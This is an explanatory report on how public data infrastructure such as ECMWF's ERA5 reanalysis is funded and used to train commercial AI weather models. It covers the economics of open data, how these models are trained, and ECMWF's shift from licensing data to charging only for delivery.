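# Paying for the public data infrastructure that trains commercial AI

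## How open public data are paid for

Public-interest data infrastructure consists of the instruments, archives, staff and institutions that collect, check and publish data for general use. Examples include national weather services, satellite programmes that photograph the Earth's surface, the databases where biologists deposit protein structures and genetic sequences, and Wikipedia. This report uses "infrastructure" in the legal scholar Brett Frischmann's sense of "shared means to many ends", a phrase from his book on the subject that Benkler quotes in a review. Much of what these producers publish is open data, which anyone may use, change and share for any purpose, subject at most to requirements to credit the source or share under the same terms.

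Companies now train commercial AI models on open data, and the licences seldom require them to pay. Whether this leaves the data's producers poorer or weaker, or only unpaid, depends a good deal on how they are funded.

### Who pays

Taxes pay for most weather services and satellite programmes. Some international bodies, such as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, collect contributions from their member states. Scientific databases depend largely on research grants, and Wikipedia on donations and the unpaid work of its editors. A few agencies also sell data or services. The mix of funding differs by country. *Policy and Economic Framework for Public-Purpose Environmental Information Systems*, a 2001 text from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reports that the main American producers of environmental information are tax-funded agencies and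 non-profit research organisations, while some European agencies recover their costs from users.

In *The Economics of Public Sector Information*, the economist Rufus Pollock describes three ways to fund public data. A government can pay from general revenue, charge the people who use the data, or charge the people who add to them. A company register can easily fund itself the third way, because every new firm must register and the fee is a trivial part of the cost of starting a business. Meteorological data have no equivalent registrants to charge, which leaves only taxpayers and users, apart from donors. If users get the data free, taxpayers pay nearly all the cost.

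### Cheap to copy, expensive to make

Satellites, radars and the people who check their output cost the same however many people download the data, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. The National Academies give the example of a hypothetical company that spends $100 million producing a dataset and expects 10,000 sales, so it must charge at least $10,000 a copy. If the contract does not forbid copying, an intermediary can buy one copy for a group of 100 users and charge each of them $100. Someone else can buy one of those copies and sell ten more at $10. The price falls towards the cost of copying, and the company never recovers its $100 million.

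Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to keep people out. A common-pool resource is equally hard to keep people out of, but each use leaves less for others. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, give irrigation systems and libraries as examples. Published data are a public good, but the computers that deliver them are not, because a server can answer only so many requests at once. Hess and Ostrom count shared facilities such as mainframe computers and the Internet among common-pool resources. A crawler (a program that downloads web pages automatically and in bulk) takes nothing away from an encyclopedia article, but it can slow the site for other readers.

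A commons is a shared resource governed by rules that its users and producers make and enforce. Sustaining the Knowledge Commons' *Open access versus the commons* contrasts this with an open-access resource. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew her design principles for durable commons from groups that made such rules, mostly for fisheries and water. Wikipedia fits the definition because its editors make its policies, but a government weather archive that anyone may download usually does not.

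The word "commons" also invites a false comparison with overgrazed pasture. Pollock's *The Knowledge Commons is Different* argues that people cannot destroy knowledge by using it too much, and that the real difficulty is getting enough people to help produce it. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless likens AI developers' conduct to the tragedy of the commons, in which a few people exhaust a shared pool. Pollock seems right about the data, but the comparison works better for bandwidth and volunteers' time, which do run out.

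### Why economists recommend giving the data away

Marginal cost pricing means charging only what it costs to supply one more user, which for data is close to zero. The argument for it is that a higher price turns away people who would have gained from the data at no cost to anyone. Arrow (1962) held in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that information should be free to users apart from the cost of transmitting it. The National Academies likewise recommended that environmental data produced by the US government be available for no more than the cost of reproduction, with no restrictions on use.

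Pollock calculates the gain from making a dataset free. Let F be the dataset's yearly fixed cost, and suppose users currently cover it by paying a price p for each of q copies, so F = pq. If the price falls to zero, the treasury must cover F. Existing users save F, and new users gain as well. With a straight-line demand curve, the new users' gain is the area of a triangle whose height is p and whose base is the rise in use. That rise is εq, where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by one percent. The area is therefore εpq/2, or εF/2.

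If a pound in users' pockets were worth as much as a pound of public money, the two F's would cancel and free access would always win. Pollock does not assume this. Public money has other uses, and he values a pound of benefit to users at θ = 0.802 of a pound in the treasury. He also multiplies the gain from new use by λ, which is at least 1, to allow for benefits that spread beyond the direct users. In the case least favourable to free access, where the government buys none of the data itself, free access is better when

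$$\lambda\varepsilon > \frac{2(1-\theta)}{\theta} \approx 0.49$$

The threshold is about 0.79 when θ is 0.718 and about 0.33 when θ is 0.857, the two ends of his range. He admits that his evidence on elasticity is limited, but most of the estimates are above 1, which is high enough even if λ is 1.

The result depends on the treasury paying F every year. Governments generally do not rely on such payments in other industries with high fixed costs and low marginal costs, such as power supply. They let companies charge above marginal cost so that customers cover the fixed costs. Pollock concedes that governments often fail to keep such commitments. His example is the Land Registry, which records property ownership in England and Wales. In the late 1980s its fees covered its costs, but it had to hand the money to central government and negotiate its budget each year. According to its managers,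 the budget fell short and a large backlog of applications built up. In 1993 it gained control of its own income, and the problem did not return, although the charging policy had not changed. Pollock concludes that how the money is guaranteed matters more than the price. He suggests binding contracts between agency and government, with a subsidy that depends partly on how much people use the data. He also notes that an agency can give away the basic data that only it can supply while charging for products that competitors could make from them.

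### Unpaid use and drain

Unpaid use is use that earns a company money and returns nothing to the producer, whether or not the producer is worse off. Drain is a loss of money, staff, contributors or capacity that the producer would not have suffered without the commercial AI use. Much unpaid use causes little or no drain. For example, a company that downloads an archive once and builds a profitable product on it costs the archive a few pence in bandwidth.

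Drain can affect a producer in four ways, of which higher serving costs are the easiest to see. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that crawlers generated 65 percent of its most expensive traffic, according to Noroozian and colleagues.

Producers lose sales when an AI product replaces something they used to sell. For example, a weather service might give away its archive and sell tailored forecasts to shipping lines. A start-up could train a model on the archive and sell the shipping lines cheaper forecasts.

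Losing users and contributors matters most where volunteers do the work. A company owns Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, but volunteers write the answers, much as they write Wikipedia. Noroozian and colleagues cite a study which found that six months after the release of ChatGPT, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25 percent relative to comparable sites in Russia and China.

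Lost political support for the budget is the hardest to observe. A finance minister who sees companies selling good forecasts may decide that the state can spend less on forecasting, even if the companies' models start from the state's observations.

Proving drain requires showing a loss, linking it to AI use, and comparing it with what would have happened anyway. A loss usually appears in the accounts. The link is harder to show because producers can seldom trace what happens to a dataset after a developer trains a model on it. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) reports this complaint from a group of nineteen senior practitioners in statistics, open science and digital policy. The group also described rising security costs, ageing systems and funders withdrawing for their own reasons, any of which could shrink a producer's budget without AI companies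 being involved.

Estimating AI's effect therefore requires a comparison. The Stack Overflow study uses activity on sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not readily available, to estimate what would have happened elsewhere without it. This assumes that activity on the sites would otherwise have moved together. If some Russian and Chinese programmers got round the restrictions, the 25 percent figure is probably an underestimate. Few data producers can make a similar comparison. For example, a national weather service has no close counterpart in a country without AI.

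### An invented budget

In this invented example, an agency spends 102 million euros a year, 100 million on producing data and 2 million on serving them to users. Taxpayers provide 90 million and sales bring in 12 million. Then AI companies start using its data. Within a year, downloads triple, which adds 4 million to serving costs. The agency also loses half its sales, worth 6 million, and the government cuts its grant by 10 percent, or 9 million.

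| Million euros a year | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Producing data | 100 | 100 |
| Serving users | 2 | 6 |
| **Total spending** | **102** | **106** |
| Tax grant | 90 | 81 |
| Sales | 12 | 6 |
| **Total income** | **102** | **87** |
| **Shortfall** | **0** | **19** |

If the agency closes the 19 million gap by cutting production, it has 81 million left for work that used to cost 100 million. The crawlers account for 4 million of the gap, though they would probably attract most of the complaints. Charging every downloader the exact cost of delivery would recover the 6 million serving bill but leave a shortfall of 13 million.

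The 19 million may not all be drain. If the government cut its other scientific agencies, whose data no AI company wants, by 7 percent in the same year, then 6.3 million of the 9 million would probably have been lost anyway, and the drain would be 12.7 million. It would be smaller still if the shipping customers had already been leaving for a rival with better service. The calculation leaves out what the AI companies earned from the data, because the agency's shortfall would be the same whether they made 500 million euros or lost money.

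### The argument that nothing is wrong

Many supporters of open data would reply that the policy was meant to let companies build products on public data, and that a data producer has no more claim on the proceeds than a road authority has on the profits of haulage companies. Economists call a benefit that one party's activity gives to others without payment a positive externality, or spillover. A long tradition holds that producers should capture such benefits, because otherwise they will produce too little. *Spillovers*, by the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Brett Frischmann (2006), argues instead that society must give innovators some incentive in advance but need not let them capture the full value of what they make, and that uncaptured benefits appear to encourage further innovation.

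Frischmann (2009), in *Spillovers Theory and Its Conceptual Boundaries*, argues that many externalities are "irrelevant", meaning that the producer would behave the same way whether or not it captured the benefit. Making the beneficiary pay in these cases may be fair, but it only moves wealth from one party to another and does not produce more data. Frischmann also argues that even where payment would change the producer's behaviour, charging can do more harm than good, because users may themselves create benefits that they cannot capture. For example, a start-up that makes flood warnings more accurate earns less than the warnings are worth to the people downstream. If it must pay for the data, it may do less or drop the service.

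Harold Demsetz, the economist whose work on property rights Frischmann was criticising, replied that nobody had shown that any other institution measures what people want better than the market does. He also pointed out that collecting payment has costs, so it is sometimes not worth doing. Frischmann accepts the point about costs, which if anything helps his case.

Frischmann's term "irrelevant externality" roughly describes the hypothetical agency's situation when AI companies profit from its data and its budget still balances. He also warns that claims about lost incentives depend on a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and that measurements are scarce. So the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims that AI companies are draining the agency's resources.

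But the theory assumes a producer with a reason and the means to keep producing. Arrow recognized, in the same passage where he argued for free information, that a price of zero makes the best use of existing information but gives no incentive to produce more. He thought an ideal socialist economy would solve this by rewarding inventors separately from any charge to users. Tax-funded data apply that solution on a small scale, and they work as long as taxpayers keep paying. Zable and Verhulst report that the practitioners in their study see a growing "who pays?" dilemma, as hosting and security costs rise while some funders pull back.

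AI developers might in principle pay for open data, since they need it. Invest in Open Infrastructure, a non-profit that studies how to fund shared research services, argued in April 2026 that losing reliable sources would lower the quality of the companies' own training data. But every developer benefits no matter which one pays. Pollock compares this sort of problem to guard duty, where one of ten guards can probably take a nap, but the city is in danger if all ten do. Invest in Open Infrastructure leaves open whether the companies' self-interest will achieve more than legal and technical barriers have.

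## ERA5 and the AI weather models trained on it

ERA5 is the default training data for most of the world's leading AI weather models, whether companies, research groups or national weather services built them, according to *Powering the AI weather revolution* by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF produces this public dataset for Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by running one forecasting system over decades of observations. It gives temperature, wind, humidity, pressure and many other quantities for every hour since 1940, on a global grid with points about 31 kilometres apart and 137 levels from the ground to the upper atmosphere.

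### How ECMWF makes it

Measurements leave large gaps, especially over oceans, deserts and the poles. ECMWF fills these gaps using a physics-based forecasting model. It used the same version of the model for every year of ERA5, the one that produced its daily forecasts for most of 2016, so that software upgrades would not look like changes in the climate.

ERA5 is calculated in 12-hour windows (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020, *The ERA5 global reanalysis*). A short forecast from the previous window supplies a first guess. The system compares this guess with the observations in the new window, then adjusts the starting state until a forecast run from it fits the observations as well as their likely errors allow. Meteorologists call this blending of forecast and observations data assimilation. The system also estimates the bias of individual instruments, such as a satellite channel that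 always reads slightly warm.

The principle is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose the first guess for a town is 14°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 12°C with a typical error of 1 degree. The best combination weights each value by the inverse of its squared error:

$$x = \frac{14/2^2 + 12/1^2}{1/2^2 + 1/1^2} = 12.4$$

If there is no thermometer in or near the town, and no satellite reading, the answer stays at 14. ERA5 would then contain the model's guess, and users couldn't tell from the temperature field alone that no measurement was behind it. ECMWF also publishes an uncertainty estimate, which it gets by running ten slightly different versions of the assimilation.

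ERA5 used 87 billion observations for 1979 to 2018, according to Bell (2020). The European Union pays for ERA5 through the Copernicus Climate Change Service. The EU's work programme for Copernicus, *Radni program Svemirski program Unije* (2021), allots ECMWF €411 million for 2021 to 2027, or about €59 million a year. That money also covers an air-quality service and data platforms. Anyone may use ERA5 free of charge. In 2026 ECMWF released a copy formatted for machine learning, under a licence that requires only credit (ECMWF, *Reanalysis*, 2026).

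ERA6, the successor to ERA5, is in production with a grid more than twice as fine. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues expect to publish the first data towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*). They split the record into ten-year streams, each of which takes slightly more than a year to compute. They also cite a 2024 study's conservative estimate that ERA5's marginal value to society exceeds €1 billion a year.

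### How a model learns from it

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its weather model GraphCast on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). The paper appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in *Science* in 2023. At six-hour intervals, the data make up about 57,000 snapshots of the global atmosphere. Each snapshot has 227 values at each of 1,038,240 grid points, or about 236 million numbers.

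Training starts with two consecutive ERA5 snapshots, such as midnight and 6 a.m. on a day in 1994. From these, GraphCast, a neural network with 36.7 million adjustable parameters, predicts the weather at noon. The training program measures the error against ERA5's noon snapshot and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this many times with other dates.

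A model that predicts only six hours ahead isn't much use, so the program also feeds the network its own output. The predicted noon and the real 6 a.m. become the inputs for a prediction of 6 p.m., and so on. If X is a snapshot, f the network and θ its parameters, the first two steps are

$$\hat{X}_{t+1} = f_\theta(X_t, X_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{X}_{t+2} = f_\theta(\hat{X}_{t+1}, X_t)$$

and training looks for the θ that minimises the average squared error over N steps,

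$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \operatorname{mean}_i \; w_i\left(\hat{X}_{t+k,i} - X_{t+k,i}\right)^2$$

where i runs over every grid point, variable and height, and the weights w make some heights count for more than others. Lam and colleagues raised N from 1 to 12 during training, that is, from six hours to three days. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Nobody gave the network any equations of atmospheric physics.

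Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Once trained, it produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast, HRES, took around an hour on a supercomputer. On weather from 2018, which was not in its training data, GraphCast was more accurate than HRES on 90.3 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere.

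That score needs a qualification, because minimising squared error rewards blurry forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring a town a 20 metre-per-second wind or none. A forecast of 20 has an expected squared error of 200, while a forecast of 10, which is certain to be wrong, has one of 100. To check whether blurring explained their result, Lam and colleagues blurred both systems' forecasts by the amount that most reduced each system's error. GraphCast still had the lower error on 88 percent of the targets.

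### Where the models stood in 2025 and 2026

Newer models deal with the storm problem by producing an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that together show the range of likely weather. For 2023 weather, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained a Google model called FGN to produce two forecasts at a time, x₁ and x₂, and scored each pair against the actual value y:

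$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|x_1 - y| + |x_2 - y|\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1 - x_2|$$

Lower scores are better. In the storm example, a pair of forecasts that are both always 10 scores 10. If each forecast is independently 20 half the time and 0 half the time, the pair's average score is 5. The model therefore now scores better by predicting storms that might happen than by predicting a half-strength storm that can't.

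FGN beat GenCast, Google's previous ensemble model and the first AI system to clearly outperform ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. FGN became the basis of Google's WeatherNext 2. In August 2026 Google released WeatherNext 3, which starts a new forecast every hour and predicts conditions at weather stations on a scale of about five kilometres.

ECMWF has run its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), every day since 2025 alongside its physics-based system. AIFS was trained on ERA5, and ECMWF now runs an ensemble version daily as well. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Olivetti and Messori in which AIFS improved considerably on HRES overall. Germany's weather service runs its own AI model, AICON, using software that ECMWF and several national services developed together.

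Other companies also trained models on ERA5. Nvidia's FourCastNet and Huawei's Pangu-Weather came before GraphCast and approached ECMWF's accuracy on a handful of variables. Microsoft's Aurora, published in *Nature* in 2025, used ERA5 as part of a larger mix of training data. The published scores don't establish which model is best. Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on 2018 weather against HRES, while Alet and colleagues tested FGN on 2023 weather, mainly against GenCast. Neither used AIFS as the baseline. The evidence supports the conclusion that AI models from both Google and ECMWF have overtaken ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on most average measures of accuracy, but not that any company is decisively ahead of the public centre that supplied its training data.

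### What a trained model needs every day

To forecast tomorrow's weather, a trained network needs an estimate of today's, which forecasters call the initial conditions. ERA5 can't supply this estimate because even its preliminary version comes out five days late.

Google depends on ECMWF for more than ERA5. Alet and colleagues trained FGN first on ERA5 and then on the starting states of ECMWF's operational forecasts since 2016, which are available in real time. They also started FGN's forecasts from these operational states. They take the data assimilation "as a given", which is standard practice, so the most laborious part of each forecast happens before Google's model runs.

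According to *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026), ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and makes around 60 million quality-controlled ones available to its forecasting system, most of them from about 90 satellite instruments. Agencies in Europe, the United States and China operate many of these instruments. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys supply the rest, and forecasters also use them to detect errors in the satellite readings.

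Companies that had downloaded ERA5 would still have their copies and trained models if the EU withdrew it. But if the public centres stopped estimating the current state of the atmosphere, models like GraphCast could only extend the last state they had, and their forecasts would be useless within two weeks or so.

Companies don't have to rely on ECMWF, but the alternative suppliers are also public. The Canadian weather service publishes its own estimates of current weather, and *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes adapting GraphCast to them. NOAA, the American agency that includes the National Weather Service, has run GraphCast using its own estimates. For past weather, the main alternatives to ERA5 come from NASA and the Japanese and Chinese weather agencies.

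### Could companies do without the public centres?

A company could try to replace the reanalysis it trains on, the daily assimilation, or the observations. Engineers have made some progress on the first two.

WeatherNext 3 takes in live images from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, and trains directly on weather station readings. Ars Technica's *Update to Google's AI weather model improves forecast accuracy* (2026) reports that this shortens the delay between current conditions and a new forecast. Aardvark, which Anna Allen and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, goes further and calculates forecasts from observations without a separate assimilation system. It still relied on the public centres, because its developers used ERA5 as a training target. GraphDOP, an experimental ECMWF model, learns from observations alone, without reanalysis.

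Mozaffari and colleagues expect dependence on ERA5 to last until models of this kind predict as well as the others. Bauer, Dueben and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning and a changing economy in weather and climate prediction*, thought weather forecasting might be able to bypass physics-based models, but only as far as the observations are complete and representative. Where observations are sparse, physics-based models estimate what nobody measured. Four of the seven authors worked at, or had close ties to, public forecasting and climate centres, which may have influenced their view, though the argument follows from how data assimilation works. AI results since then have weakened the case for using physics in the forecast itself more than the case for using it to reconstruct past weather.

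Even a perfect version of Aardvark would need observations, and companies have replaced much less of the public system here. WindBorne Systems flies balloons that stay up for days, and Tomorrow.io has launched small weather satellites. Their data can fill important gaps, and selling them might well be profitable. But a forecast more than a few days ahead needs observations from the whole planet, and no private network comes close to the 90 or so satellite instruments that ECMWF draws on. A company that learned to forecast directly from observations could do without ECMWF's assimilation, but it would still need the agencies that launch the satellites.

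### The cost of training and the cost of observing

GraphCast's training run used about 900 chip-days. FGN's four networks took 490 chip-days each, or about 1,960 in total. The table converts these figures to dollars at an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour. The satellite figures come from London Economics' *Aeolus Value of Information Study* (2022), which assessed Aeolus, a European satellite that measured winds with a laser, and its planned successor.

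| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---:|
| One training run of GraphCast | $0.1 million |
| One training run of FGN | $0.24 million |
| EU funding for ECMWF's Copernicus work, 2021–2027 | €411 million |
| Aeolus-1, one satellite mission | €480 million |
| EU Copernicus funding for EUMETSAT, the European weather satellite agency, 2021–2027 | €735 million |
| Aeolus-2, one satellite mission | €1,105 million |
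| EU Copernicus funding for the European Space Agency, 2021–2027 | €4,115 million |

The training figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and the earlier research that made the final run possible. If the true cost of FGN were a hundred times higher, it would still be about a twentieth of the cost of Aeolus-1. The European Space Agency's spending, by contrast, overstates the cost of weather data, because much of it pays for satellites that photograph land and sea and contribute little to weather forecasts.

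The gap remains large after these corrections, but it shows that AI weather models depend on public spending, not that they drain it. Governments bought the satellites to forecast the weather and monitor the climate, and would have spent the same if no company had trained a model. ERA5's budget does not seem to have suffered from its popularity with AI companies. The EU is paying for a successor, and ECMWF cites demand from AI developers as a reason reanalysis matters. Of the four channels, higher serving costs are probably real, since the climate service now has 390,000 registered users, but ECMWF presents that number as an achievement. Sales are a separate matter. *From Licensing to Open Access* (2026) explains that ECMWF gives its data away and charges for operational delivery.

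The more serious risk is political. Bauer and colleagues warned in 2023 of momentum towards replacing both physics-based methods and the whole public forecasting infrastructure. A minister who looks only at the top two rows of the table could easily conclude that forecasting has become cheap.

### What the companies give back

The companies have shared a good deal of knowledge in return. Google published GraphCast's method and released its weights, the trained parameters that let others run and adapt the model, which allowed Canada and NOAA to use it. In August 2026 Google also released the original WeatherNext model as open source, according to Engadget's *Google's new AI weather model uses live satellite data for higher-resolution forecasts*. The public can get GenCast's forecasts through Google's cloud services, under Google's terms of use.

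Some of this has benefited ERA5 itself. In 2026 Christensen and colleagues used GraphCast, a company's model trained on ERA5, to identify an error in ERA5's near-surface temperatures. Three of the paper's six authors have also published work on ECMWF's assimilation system. Mozaffari and colleagues cite the paper for systematic errors in the Ethiopian highlands. Ideas have also travelled the other way, since Alet and colleagues list an ensemble version of AIFS among the models that use methods similar to FGN's.

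Open weights save a weather service the compute needed to train a model, which for another GraphCast would cost about $100,000 by the estimate above. Many national services could afford that. They would find it harder to replace the design and the months of experiments behind the model, which publication also makes free. But companies don't have to publish, and they can stop when a model becomes valuable enough to keep. The model that Google opened in August 2026 was an earlier one than WeatherNext 3, which powers Google Search, Maps and the Gemini app.

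Money has been scarcer, and the best recent example is funding for an organisation that does not produce ERA5. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 4 November 2026 that Google was giving the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, about $5 million plus $1.8 million in cloud credits. Ai2 will use the funding to turn NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physics with machine learning, into an open tool for projecting the climate 5 to 50 years ahead. It plans to add an ocean to the model and release the training code.

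NeuralGCM was also trained on ERA5. ECMWF, which made the data, and the EU, which paid for it, receive nothing from the grant. The cash part is roughly what the EU pays ECMWF each month for its Copernicus work. The gift has some public value, since anyone, including ECMWF, will be able to use the result. But it pays for another model, chosen by the donor, and does nothing to keep satellites or reanalyses running. Data producers can't plan budgets around gifts like this, even generous ones.

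### Where ERA5 is weak

In the temperature example, a town without a thermometer kept the model's guess of 14°C. Mozaffari and colleagues argue that the same thing happens over large parts of the tropics, and that it is hard to see because ERA5's maps have no gaps. They cite studies that found ERA5's rainfall matches observations less well in South America, Central Africa and Southeast Asia. In the Amazon, ERA5 relies on fixed land-use maps, so it misses effects of deforestation. Reanalyses also show drying in the southern and central Amazon that station records do not. Rainfall is a particular problem because most of it comes from the forecasting model, while temperature and pressure come more directly from measurements.

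A model trained on ERA5 inherits these errors, and the usual tests may miss them. Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5, so a forecast that reproduced ERA5's mistakes in Central Africa would have counted as accurate. They left rainfall out of the scoring because ERA5's rainfall data has known biases.

Mozaffari and colleagues also argue that training favours Europe and North America because data-dense regions dominate the error that the network minimises. This is less convincing for models like GraphCast. ERA5 has a value at every grid point, so the Congo basin counts towards the error too. The better explanation is that the network learns the Congo basin's weather from a less reliable record.

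The comparison of AIFS with HRES found larger improvements in wealthier and more densely populated regions. Forecasts were less accurate in poorer countries long before AI. Linsenmeier and Shrader found that a seven-day temperature forecast in a high-income country is more accurate than a one-day forecast in a low-income one. A model that runs on a single chip could help a poor country's weather service, but it can't make up for missing observations at the start of each forecast.

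Newer data may narrow the difference. DeepMind reports that WeatherNext 3's rainfall forecasts, which draw on NASA's precipitation data, improved most in regions where forecasts had been less reliable. For ERA6, ECMWF has recovered old satellite records and collected more surface measurements, and it found significant gains in the southern hemisphere in tests. Both improvements came from better observations, and in both cases public agencies supplied much of the data.

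Mozaffari and colleagues find strong demand for forecasts and almost none for collecting data. New weather stations would probably help most in places with few customers who can pay for a forecast. Where the rules on exchanging observations allow it, the stations' readings would improve everyone's forecasts, so any company that paid for a station would help its competitors as much as itself.

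## The European weather centre's move from selling data to selling delivery

ECMWF can give ERA5 away because the European Union pays for it. ECMWF's member states fund its daily forecasts through a separate budget, and until October 2025 it sold most of these forecasts to companies under licences that forbade passing the data on. AI developers want these data too, as Google did for FGN.

ECMWF now publishes its entire real-time catalogue under an open licence and charges only for delivery. *From Licensing to Open Access*, which Emma Pidduck and five co-authors published in May 2026, describes the change from the inside and includes counts of customers and downloads. It is probably the best record so far of what happens when a public producer stops selling its data.

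### The old licence

ECMWF started licensing its forecasts in the 1980s at the request of its member states. They wanted a return on public money and wanted their own weather services to remain the main distributors at home. Until June 2021, ECMWF could license data only outside its member states, or inside those that had delegated licensing to it.

ECMWF charged a fixed price per unit of data. The number of units depended on how many weather variables a customer ordered, the area they covered and their resolution. ECMWF called the total charge for the units the "information cost" and capped it at €140,000 a year. Delivery originally added 20 percent. For example, at the 2020 price of €0.60 a unit, an order of 100,000 units would have cost €60,000 for the data and €12,000 for delivery.

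Customers could use the data but not redistribute them. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Drives Weather Data Demand Surge for Europe’s Top Forecaster* (2025), a Bloomberg story, the rule even stopped shipping companies from sending forecasts to their own fleets. But many customers were weather companies that turned ECMWF's forecasts into products to sell. The licence therefore let them sell "value-added services". A service was "retrievable" if a buyer could recover ECMWF's data from it without much effort, and the company could supply it only to clearly identified customers under controlled conditions. The company could share other services, called "non-retrievable", more widely.

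A weather map published as an image is non-retrievable because nobody can easily turn its colours back into the original numbers. A file of ECMWF's temperatures converted to Fahrenheit is retrievable because anyone can convert them back. The rule addresses the problem in the National Academies' example, where one buyer's copy undercuts every later sale.

Most real products fell somewhere between the map and the Fahrenheit file. Pidduck and colleagues report that some customers made trivial changes to the data to get round the ban, and that others built substantial businesses on "ECMWF-derived" data after making changes of doubtful importance. ECMWF eventually settled such cases on the principle that a company that had truly transformed the data could not use ECMWF's name to sell them, because they were no longer ECMWF's. Customers did much of the policing by reporting rivals they suspected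 of cheating. Even so, the disputes took up a lot of staff time and soured relations with users.

According to Pidduck and colleagues, Google has since adopted the same two categories, with the same names, in its 2025 terms for real-time WeatherNext data. Under those terms, colouring, formatting, compressing or taking a subset of the data does not count as adding value. Google, whose models depend on ECMWF's data, therefore imposed restrictions on its own forecasts in the same year that ECMWF dropped similar ones. ECMWF's new licence allows this because it requires only credit. ECMWF loses no money when Google restricts its forecasts, so this is not drain, but Google is taking data on open terms and offering its own on closed ones.

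### Why ECMWF gave up the income

Under the EU's 2019 Open Data Directive, public bodies should let others reuse their information, preferably at no cost. ECMWF is not an EU institution, but most of its member states belong to the EU. The Copernicus data it produced for the EU had also been free since 2015, while its own forecasts were not. In December 2019 its Council of member states decided to move gradually to open data. Since June 2024, an EU regulation on "high-value datasets" has required public bodies across the EU to publish meteorological data free of charge, so many national weather services now face the same change.

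*ECMWF moves to open data* (Venuti, Rabier and colleagues, 2021) described the centre's first plans, which were to open only part of its catalogue by 2025 and gradually reduce its budget's dependence on data charges, while continuing to charge for delivery.

Most member states supported openness, and many had asked for it, but they disagreed about who would make up the lost income. Each step toward open data might mean higher national contributions, and few governments would commit to those before seeing the results. According to ECMWF's *Financial Statements of Account 2024*, sales of forecasts and data brought in £12.6 million that year and the states contributed £62.7 million, so replacing all the sales income would have raised contributions by about a fifth. Denmark's government had paid extra for its weather service to release its data, but ECMWF had no such supplement.

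ECMWF therefore moved in yearly steps. Each year it set a limit on the income it could lose from data charges, then worked out which extra variables or finer resolution it could give away within that limit. It added the computing capacity to serve them, released the data, compared the actual loss with the forecast, and used the difference to plan the next year. Governments that feared a large bill had to accept only one year's risk at a time.

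Delivery charges also had to change, because they were a percentage of the data price and would have fallen to zero with it. In July 2022 ECMWF replaced the percentage with a charge for volume and a separate charge for the level of service.

### Lower prices, higher sales

The table shows the price cuts next to ECMWF's income. The income figures come from ECMWF's accounts for 2020, 2022 and 2024, and the prices come from its notices to customers.

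| Year | Unit price at year end | Yearly cap at year end | Sales of forecasts and data | Share of total revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | €0.60 | €140,000 | £11.0 million | 8.1% |
| 2021 | €0.50 | €140,000 | £12.1 million | 9.2% |
| 2022 | €0.50 | €100,000 | £12.9 million | 9.4% |
| 2023 | €0.25 | €70,000 | £13.7 million | 8.0% |
| 2024 | €0.15 | €47,500 | £12.6 million | 6.6% |

The unit price fell by three quarters in four years, but sales were higher at the end than at the start. Kuilman, Parodi and colleagues, in *Progress on the implementation of the ECMWF open data*, list among the difficulties of the transition that revenue from data charges kept rising for a while, although ECMWF had promised its member states a controlled decrease.

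Sales income rises after a price cut when the elasticity of demand is above 1, as it is in most of the estimates Pollock collected. The table can't confirm his figures, because demand was also growing for other reasons, including AI, and some of the sales income probably came from delivery charges. Insurance Journal reports that the number of commercial licensees rose almost 20 percent in 2024, to more than 800, and that ECMWF's scientists and officials credited AI, since customers were feeding the data into new machine learning tools. Nearly half the licensees were energy companies, including traders who bet on how much power wind and sunshine will produce. In these years, commercial AI seems to have brought ECMWF customers rather than reduced its sales.

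The share of revenue in the table understates the importance of sales, because ECMWF's total includes large EU grants for Copernicus and other programmes, and £16.6 million of tax that ECMWF collects on its own salaries and records as both income and spending. Sales were 13.9 percent of the £90.3 million that funded its core work, which includes the daily forecasts. That share is large enough for governments to notice, but a producer that depends on sales would have far more at risk.

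Pidduck and colleagues put total income from data charges at about €135 million, but date it to 2008–2025 in their text and to 2014–2025 in a figure caption. The caption is probably right, because their records begin in 2014 and the centre's accounts also fit that date. The accounts for 2014 and 2016 show sales of between £4.4 million and £6.1 million a year from 2013 to 2016. If sales then rose evenly until 2019, the total for 2014 to 2024 is about £104 million, or €122 million at €1.17 to the pound, and most of another year would bring it to roughly €135 million. Starting in 2008 would add about €30 million if sales in the six extra years matched those of 2013. This check isn't conclusive, because a 2008 start would fit equally well if about a fifth of the sales in the accounts were delivery charges.

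### What is free and what costs money

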